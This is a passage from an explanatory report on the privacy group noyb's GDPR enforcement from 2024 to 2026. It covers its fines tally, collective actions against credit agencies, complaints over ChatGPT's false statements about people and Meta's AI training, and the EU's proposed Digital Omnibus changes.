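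The EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* lists the case as national, so the cross-border procedure does not explain why it took almost seven years.

### What the totals measure

In late October 2026, noyb counted 890 cases since its founding, 408 of them pending, and about €2 billion in fines. It had 5,560 supporting members.

If noyb counts each complaint as a case, its bulk filings of 101 complaints about data transfers and 422 about cookie banners make up more than half of the total. The 482 cases that are no longer pending include withdrawals and defeats as well as wins. noyb selects cases that it expects to win and files them where conditions look favourable, so its success rate would not show how well the GDPR works for an ordinary complainant.

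The fines are even more concentrated, with Meta and Google accounting for about 96 percent of the total on noyb's own list. The largest, Meta's €1.2 billion fine, came from an inquiry the Irish DPC opened after Schrems II. Companies have not yet paid many of the fines because appeals are pending.

The total is still remarkable for an organisation with 20 staff. *Numbers and Figures*, by CMS, a law firm that tracks GDPR penalties, put all recorded GDPR fines at about €6.11 billion by March 2026. noyb's share would be roughly a third, though the comparison is loose because noyb also counts fines under separate EU rules on cookies and email advertising.

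### From regulators to courts

Since 2024 noyb has been a qualified entity in Austria and Ireland, a status open only to non-profit organisations. This lets it sue in any EU country on behalf of groups of consumers under the EU's collective redress directive. It can seek an injunction, which orders a company to stop a practice, or compensation for everyone who has joined the action. These lawsuits go straight to a judge, without a lead authority or the EDPB. noyb now calls collective redress its "primary new approach to enforcement".

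Its first target is CRIF, a credit agency that rates the creditworthiness of millions of people in Austria. A low score can stop someone from getting a phone or electricity contract. According to noyb, most scores are based on little more than address, age and gender. In 2025 more than 2,400 people gave noyb copies of their CRIF data, including over 28,000 scores. Men scored significantly worse than women, and people in cities scored worse than people in rural areas. These differences alone do not prove that the scores are wrong, so noyb asked a professor of financial mathematics to compare the scores with the participants' actual finances.

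The dispute began with a complaint in March 2021. CRIF had bought addresses and other data from AZ Direct, which sells data for postal advertising. The GDPR generally forbids companies to reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The Austrian authority and the Federal Administrative Court agreed with noyb, but, according to noyb's *Oberster Gerichtshof*, the two companies refused to implement the decisions.

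In June 2026 noyb filed for an injunction against CRIF. News.at's *Datenschützer von Noyb klagen Kreditauskunftei CRIF* (2026) reported Schrems's announcement that a collective action for damages would follow in the second half of the year, at no financial risk to participants. In August the Austrian Supreme Court ruled in separate cases that CRIF's purchase of data from address publishers was unlawful. These rulings settle an important part of noyb's argument before its own case has had a hearing. Participants will still have to show that they suffered damage, since the Court of Justice has held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. On 1 September noyb was still signing people up for the collective action.

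noyb is preparing a similar case in Germany against the credit agency SCHUFA, which it accuses of keeping old credit data in a "shadow database". SCHUFA rejected the allegations, and noyb said in September that it would seek an injunction.

### The objections and Schrems' answer

noyb's worst relations are with the Irish DPC. In 2020 it published an open letter accusing the regulator of working too slowly and of holding ten meetings with Facebook before the GDPR took effect. In November 2021 the Irish DPC demanded that noyb sign a confidentiality agreement in the Facebook case, which it said was needed to protect the procedure. noyb refused, and the regulator excluded it. noyb then reported the Irish DPC to Austrian prosecutors for possible corruption, on the theory that the regulator had offered a complainant its procedural rights in return for silence. That was a strained use of criminal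 law, and the report does not appear to have led to charges.

By January 2024 the Irish DPC had imposed €2.86 billion in fines, more than any other country's authority, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). But it imposed the largest fine, on Meta, only because the EDPB overruled it. noyb calculates that only 0.26 percent of Irish cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, compared with an EU average of 1.3 percent. Many complaints are minor and do not call for a fine, so the low EU average is weaker evidence of failure than noyb suggests. The differences between countries are harder to dismiss, with a rate of 6.84 percent in Slovakia and 0.03 percent in the Netherlands.

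Businesses object that noyb's reading of the law is rigid and expensive. Google argued in the Analytics cases that authorities should consider how likely American agencies were to want the data, but the Austrian authority found no basis for this in the GDPR's transfer rules. The German weather app WetterOnline refused an access request, saying that answering it would take disproportionate effort. News publishers say they need to offer readers a choice between tracking and a subscription in order to pay for journalism. noyb replies that personalised advertising brings in only about 5 percent of newspaper and magazine revenue, and that this pay-or-accept model raises total revenue by less than 1 percent. But these are averages, and a site that depends on online advertising could lose far more.

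In his preface to the 2025 report, Schrems blames authorities that see their job as helping business, politicians who interfere with those authorities, and judges who would rather avoid digital cases. He does not think the GDPR itself is the main problem. Fines matter in this account because they change how companies weigh compliance. In a 2024 noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67 percent said a fine against their own company would make its managers more willing to comply, and 61.5 percent said even fines against others had an effect.

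Lack of funding is also part of the problem. The Austrian authority cut back its work in September 2025 because of budget cuts. Together with the digital rights group epicenter.works, noyb complained to the European Commission that Austria was breaking its duty to fund the authority properly. Filing hundreds of complaints on one day adds to such an authority's workload, though noyb would answer that each concerns a real website.

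The EU has tried to speed up cross-border cases with a GDPR Procedural Regulation, which applies from April 2027. Schrems had hoped for simple deadlines and firm rights for complainants. In noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), he warned that the final text could make enforcement "much slower and more complicated". Parliament and the member states added some basic rights for complainants, but noyb still considers the procedure too complex.

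## noyb against AI companies: OpenAI, Meta and the change to the GDPR, 2024 to 2026

The GDPR does not mention artificial intelligence, but it covers any use of personal data, and companies train AI models on enormous collections of text and images that contain a lot of it. In 2024 noyb began applying the existing rules to these systems. Its complaints against OpenAI concern false information that a chatbot produces about people. Its dispute with Meta is about whether a company must ask users before training a model on their posts.

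### The wrong birthday

On 29 April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a "public figure" whom noyb did not name. *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI's 'hallucinations'* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Schrems confirmed he was the complainant.

ChatGPT generates an answer by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. If that text contains little about a person's birthday, the program can still produce a plausible date. AI researchers call such inventions hallucinations.

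noyb relied on three parts of the GDPR. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate, Article 16 entitles people to have false data about them corrected, and Article 15 contains the right of access. In noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI's answer to the correction request was that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing Schrems' name, but only by blocking everything else about him as well. On access, noyb said, OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it processed, where it came from or who received it.

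Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, concluded that if a system cannot produce accurate and transparent results, nobody should use it to generate data about individuals. Taken literally, that would stop chatbots from answering questions about any living person, since all chatbots make errors.

In May 2024 the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement. A month later OpenAI replied to Schrems's access request, but noyb still considered the reply incomplete, according to the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

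OpenAI explained its difficulty with such requests in a separate case, which a person in the Netherlands had started in 2023. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), the company said that it does not sort its training data by person or index it as a search engine would. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this will not find every passage about someone. OpenAI found no trace of the complainant's address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The Irish DPC closed the case when the complainant did not respond to its last letter. OpenAI's explanation is plausible for someone with a common name and few traces online, but less convincing for Schrems, because a search for his name would presumably turn up a great deal.

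### A murder that never happened

noyb's second complaint, of 20 March 2025, concerned a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, had asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described him as a man from Trondheim who had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He has never faced any criminal charge, but he does come from Trondheim and have three sons.

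When Holmen complained, OpenAI sent him a standard reply. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) to the Norwegian authority alleges only a violation of the accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d). noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and adjust its model, and suggested a fine. noyb also argued that ChatGPT's warning to users about mistakes is no defence, because a company cannot escape a legal duty by announcing that it may not meet it.

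OpenAI has since added web search to ChatGPT, and noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that the chatbot no longer repeats the story. noyb objects that the false data may still be in the model. The complaint describes the harm to Holmen as a danger that the story might spread in his home town, not as something that had already happened. False data can breach the accuracy rule without being published, but the lack of publication could affect how severely an authority punishes the error.

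noyb tried to keep both cases away from the Irish DPC. It addressed the Norwegian complaint to OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office, opened in September 2023, was a sales outpost with no say over the model. A LinkedIn search had found 22 employees there, most of them in sales and customer support. The argument did not work. Austria and Norway both passed their cases to Ireland, where the first was still pending in October 2026 and noyb listed the second as pending in November.

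### Can a prediction be inaccurate?

Lawyers and regulators disagree about how the accuracy rule applies to a language model. One defence is that accuracy depends on the data's purpose. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the Court of Justice held that a candidate's wrong answers are not inaccurate data, because the script is there to show what the candidate knew. By analogy, a chatbot's answer might only be a record of what the model predicted. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT largely rejected this reasoning in May 2024. It said users are likely to take answers about people as fact, and that warnings help but do not satisfy the accuracy rule. Its views were preliminary and do not bind the Irish DPC.

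Another disagreement is whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that it stores only statistical relationships between fragments of words. On that view, Holmen can demand that ChatGPT answer correctly but not that OpenAI correct the model, so a filter would be enough. noyb thinks a filter only hides false data, which OpenAI continues to process. The EDPB took a middle position in December 2024, when it said that whether a given model contains personal data depends on how likely it is that someone could extract such data from it.

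Article 5(1)(d) also requires only "every reasonable step" against inaccurate data, which makes Holmen's case stronger than Schrems'. Blocking a private person's name deprives the public of almost nothing, but blocking Schrems' name would remove accurate information about a public figure along with his wrong birthday.

No authority has settled these questions in a lasting decision. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, mainly over transparency, the protection of minors and the legal ground for training. A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been Europe's only final enforcement decision on ChatGPT's launch period, and the court had not yet published its reasons. Regulators achieved more without fines. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced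 a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks.

### Meta's plan and the pause

In spring 2024 Meta told its European users that from 26 June it would use their data for "artificial intelligence technology". It did not ask for consent, and users who disagreed had to submit an objection. On 6 June noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. noyb's *Complaint* (2024) to the Irish DPC argued that the new privacy policy exempted little more than private messages between individuals, and that "AI technology" could mean anything from a photo filter to credit scoring. Meta had told the DPC that it would use only adults' public posts, but the policy did not contain that limit.

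noyb asked the authorities for urgent orders, because nobody could easily take the data back out of a trained model. Meta paused its plan later in June. The complaints had added to the pressure, but the Irish DPC had been discussing its own concerns with the company since March, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). In August the Austrian authority rejected noyb's request for an urgent procedure, partly because Meta had already stopped. The log in noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* also records its view that individuals have no right to demand such a procedure.

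During the pause, the Irish DPC asked the EDPB how companies could show that legitimate interest was an appropriate basis for building AI models (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The EDPB replied in December 2024 that it could be appropriate, depending on the circumstances. Meta then revised its plan and announced a restart for 27 May 2025. On 14 May noyb, by then a qualified entity able to sue for groups of consumers, sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, which often precedes a lawsuit.

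### The legitimate interest test

The company must first have a lawful interest and need the data to achieve it. The third and last step is to weigh that interest against users' rights.

noyb is weakest on whether Meta has a legitimate interest at all. It argued that AI is a technical means and not an interest, that making money does not count by itself, and that the interests the GDPR recognises are mostly defensive. Its usual example is a bank's security camera, which films thieves without their consent. But on 4 October 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a case about a Dutch tennis association, that a commercial interest can qualify as long as it is lawful. Two months later the EDPB gave the development of a chatbot as an example of a possible legitimate interest.

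noyb also disputed that Meta needed so much data. Meta said that its models had to learn European dialects, local knowledge and humour from the people who use them. noyb answered that posts from 10 percent of users would be enough to learn the languages, so Meta could ask for volunteers. Schrems added that other AI companies had built better models without data from social networks. That is true of some competitors, but noyb had complained in 2024 that X was training a chatbot on users' posts. It is also uncertain whether 10 percent of users would volunteer. In a Gallup survey that noyb commissioned of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, only 7 percent wanted Meta to train AI on their data. Across Europe, 7 percent would still be about 28 million people, perhaps enough for the larger languages.

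For the final step of the legitimate interest test, which weighs the company's interests against users' rights, noyb's main precedent is the 2023 *Bundeskartellamt* judgment. The Court of Justice held that legitimate interest did not cover Meta's personalised advertising without consent. Schrems asked how Meta could have a stronger claim to the same data for AI. However, advertising builds a profile of one person to influence them, whereas a language model is meant to learn general patterns from everyone. On the other hand, a user can leave an advertising system, but it is hard to remove what a model has already learned from old posts. Meta had also published some of its models for anyone to download, which makes recalling them practically impossible.

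Users' reasonable expectations also matter. noyb cited the Gallup survey as evidence that users did not expect AI training, but people can expect something they do not want. Almost three quarters of those surveyed had heard of the plan, which if anything helps Meta's case for recent posts, though not for a photo from 2009.

Meta's strongest point is the opt-out. Article 21 of the GDPR normally requires people who object to give reasons based on their particular situation, and a company can sometimes refuse. Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, pointed out that Meta accepted objections from users and non-users without conditions. He also found it illogical to demand consent from a company that can notify its users directly, when firms that collect text from the open web cannot notify most of the people mentioned in it. noyb replied that an objection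 helps only if it arrives before the training starts.

Meta's use of sensitive data is harder to defend because legitimate interest is not among the exceptions in Article 9. People who publish sensitive facts about themselves may lose some of this protection, but friends they mention do not. In Schrems' suit, the Austrian Supreme Court later applied Article 9 to all the data Meta processed together without separating the sensitive data from the rest. That ruling concerned advertising, but the same reasoning would make it difficult to justify training on unsorted posts.

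### The €200 billion estimate

In its May 2025 statement, noyb warned that Meta faced claims for damages, which it put at €200 billion by multiplying roughly 400 million monthly European users by €500 each. That is more than Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, about $165 billion.

The sum assumes that a court finds the training unlawful and that every user joins the action, proves some damage and receives the same amount. None of this is certain, and users who are under 18, objected in time or never posted publicly would have little to claim for. If 1 percent of users joined, the total would be €2 billion.

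The €500 matches what Schrems won from Facebook, and his lawyer called it a realistic lower end for other pending cases, according to JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful*. But Schrems's award was for an incomplete answer to an access request, a different kind of harm, so the estimate is best read as a negotiating figure.

### What regulators and courts decided

Meta did not abandon its plans. On 21 May 2025 the Irish DPC said that the company had adopted its recommendations. Meta had made the objection form easier to use, given people more notice, and introduced measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. The DPC required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well these safeguards worked. It did not declare the training lawful or act to prevent it. Schrems said that, as far as noyb had heard, there had been no "green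 light".

Two days later the Higher Regional Court of Cologne dismissed an urgent application by the consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia. The judges found that Meta had no less intrusive way to achieve its aim equally well, and gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. Freshfields (2025), a law firm that found the decision convincing, reported that the court considered the plan compatible with the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms. Hamburg's data protection commissioner remained critical, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). In August the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected another urgent application, from the Dutch foundation SOMI, because it had waited too long for the matter to be urgent.

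The Cologne ruling is the more important of the two because it addresses the substance, but the court issued it within days in a summary procedure, and it does not bind courts elsewhere. Meta started training on 27 May as planned.

noyb's complaints have fared badly. The Irish DPC had sent it a preliminary draft decision in April 2025, a month before the training began, and issued its decision on 16 March 2026. noyb lists that case as lost; the regulator's reasons do not appear to be public. By October 2026 six of the eleven complaints had the same status, in Ireland, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Norway, and five were pending, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*.

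noyb has not followed its letter with a lawsuit, as far as is publicly known. In noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in August 2026, it was still assessing whether to seek an injunction or damages. It describes its case against CRIF as a test for larger international actions, which may explain the delay.

noyb has brought several other AI cases. In August 2024 it complained about X's use of posts to train the chatbot Grok, which X agreed to stop after the Irish DPC took it to court, though the complaints remain pending. In June 2025 it accused the dating platform Bumble of feeding users' profiles to ChatGPT to write opening messages, after showing them an "Okay" button that looked like a request for consent but was not one. It has also asked Austrian prosecutors to investigate Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that has ignored about €100 million in European fines.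 In October 2026 it filed complaints against Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data for AI developers.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that EU legislators have been considering since. The proposed Article 88c would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, which could settle the Meta question for the future. Under the Commission's text, a person's rights could still outweigh that interest, and people would have an unconditional right to object.

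The Commission presented the package as a simplification that would maintain a "high level of protection". In the clause's favour, the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training, and a rule in the GDPR itself would give companies more certainty than an EDPB opinion. The rule would also apply to small European developers, who are less able to afford years of talks with a regulator.

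On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own version of the package. It dropped the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, a plan Schrems had condemned in his preface to noyb's annual report. It kept the AI clause as Article 88bis. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), companies could train AI on personal data where this was in their legitimate interest under Article 6, and people would have a right to object.

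noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the same text as an almost unlimited permission. noyb says that companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they use data "in the context of AI", including data from decades ago and from people who were never their customers. It considers the safeguards empty, since the Council refers to rights and duties that would apply anyway. This criticism has some force, because the ordinary right to object under Article 21 is weaker than the unconditional one in the Commission's proposal. "Automatically" is harder to defend if Article 6 still requires a balance. Schrems' own wording changed slightly on this point. In September he told noyb that AI companies' profits "would trump" the right to privacy, but in October he said they "would typically trump" it.

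Schrems called the plan a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The phrase is political, not legal, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right rather than as property. It does express his view of AI fairly well. In his public statements he has not opposed the technology itself, and he has said that the fight with Meta is about whether companies ask people for their data or simply take it. He also believes that looser rules would mostly benefit the American companies that already hold the most data, and he called the Council's text the member states' biggest gift to them yet.

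Supporters of the change draw the opposite economic conclusion. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative who used to run Meta's EU affairs office and is now one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), she would even include European data in trade talks, so that American firms at least have to pay for it. Neither she nor Schrems has offered figures to show who gains.

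The member states were divided too. Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real personal data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a special rule for one technology. noyb says that Germany supported the AI clause, while Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole. Both accounts can be true, because Germany had pressed for looser data protection rules overall and its reported objections concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

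Even if the clause becomes law, it will not decide the OpenAI complaints, because it concerns the legal ground for using data and leaves the accuracy rule in place. Parliament must agree its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, before it can negotiate a final text with the Council. Salla's fellow negotiator, the Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand, has ruled out any compromise on data protection. In October the two had more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Schrems has said that noyb may go to court to annul EU legislation that conflicts with the Charter of Fundamental Rights.
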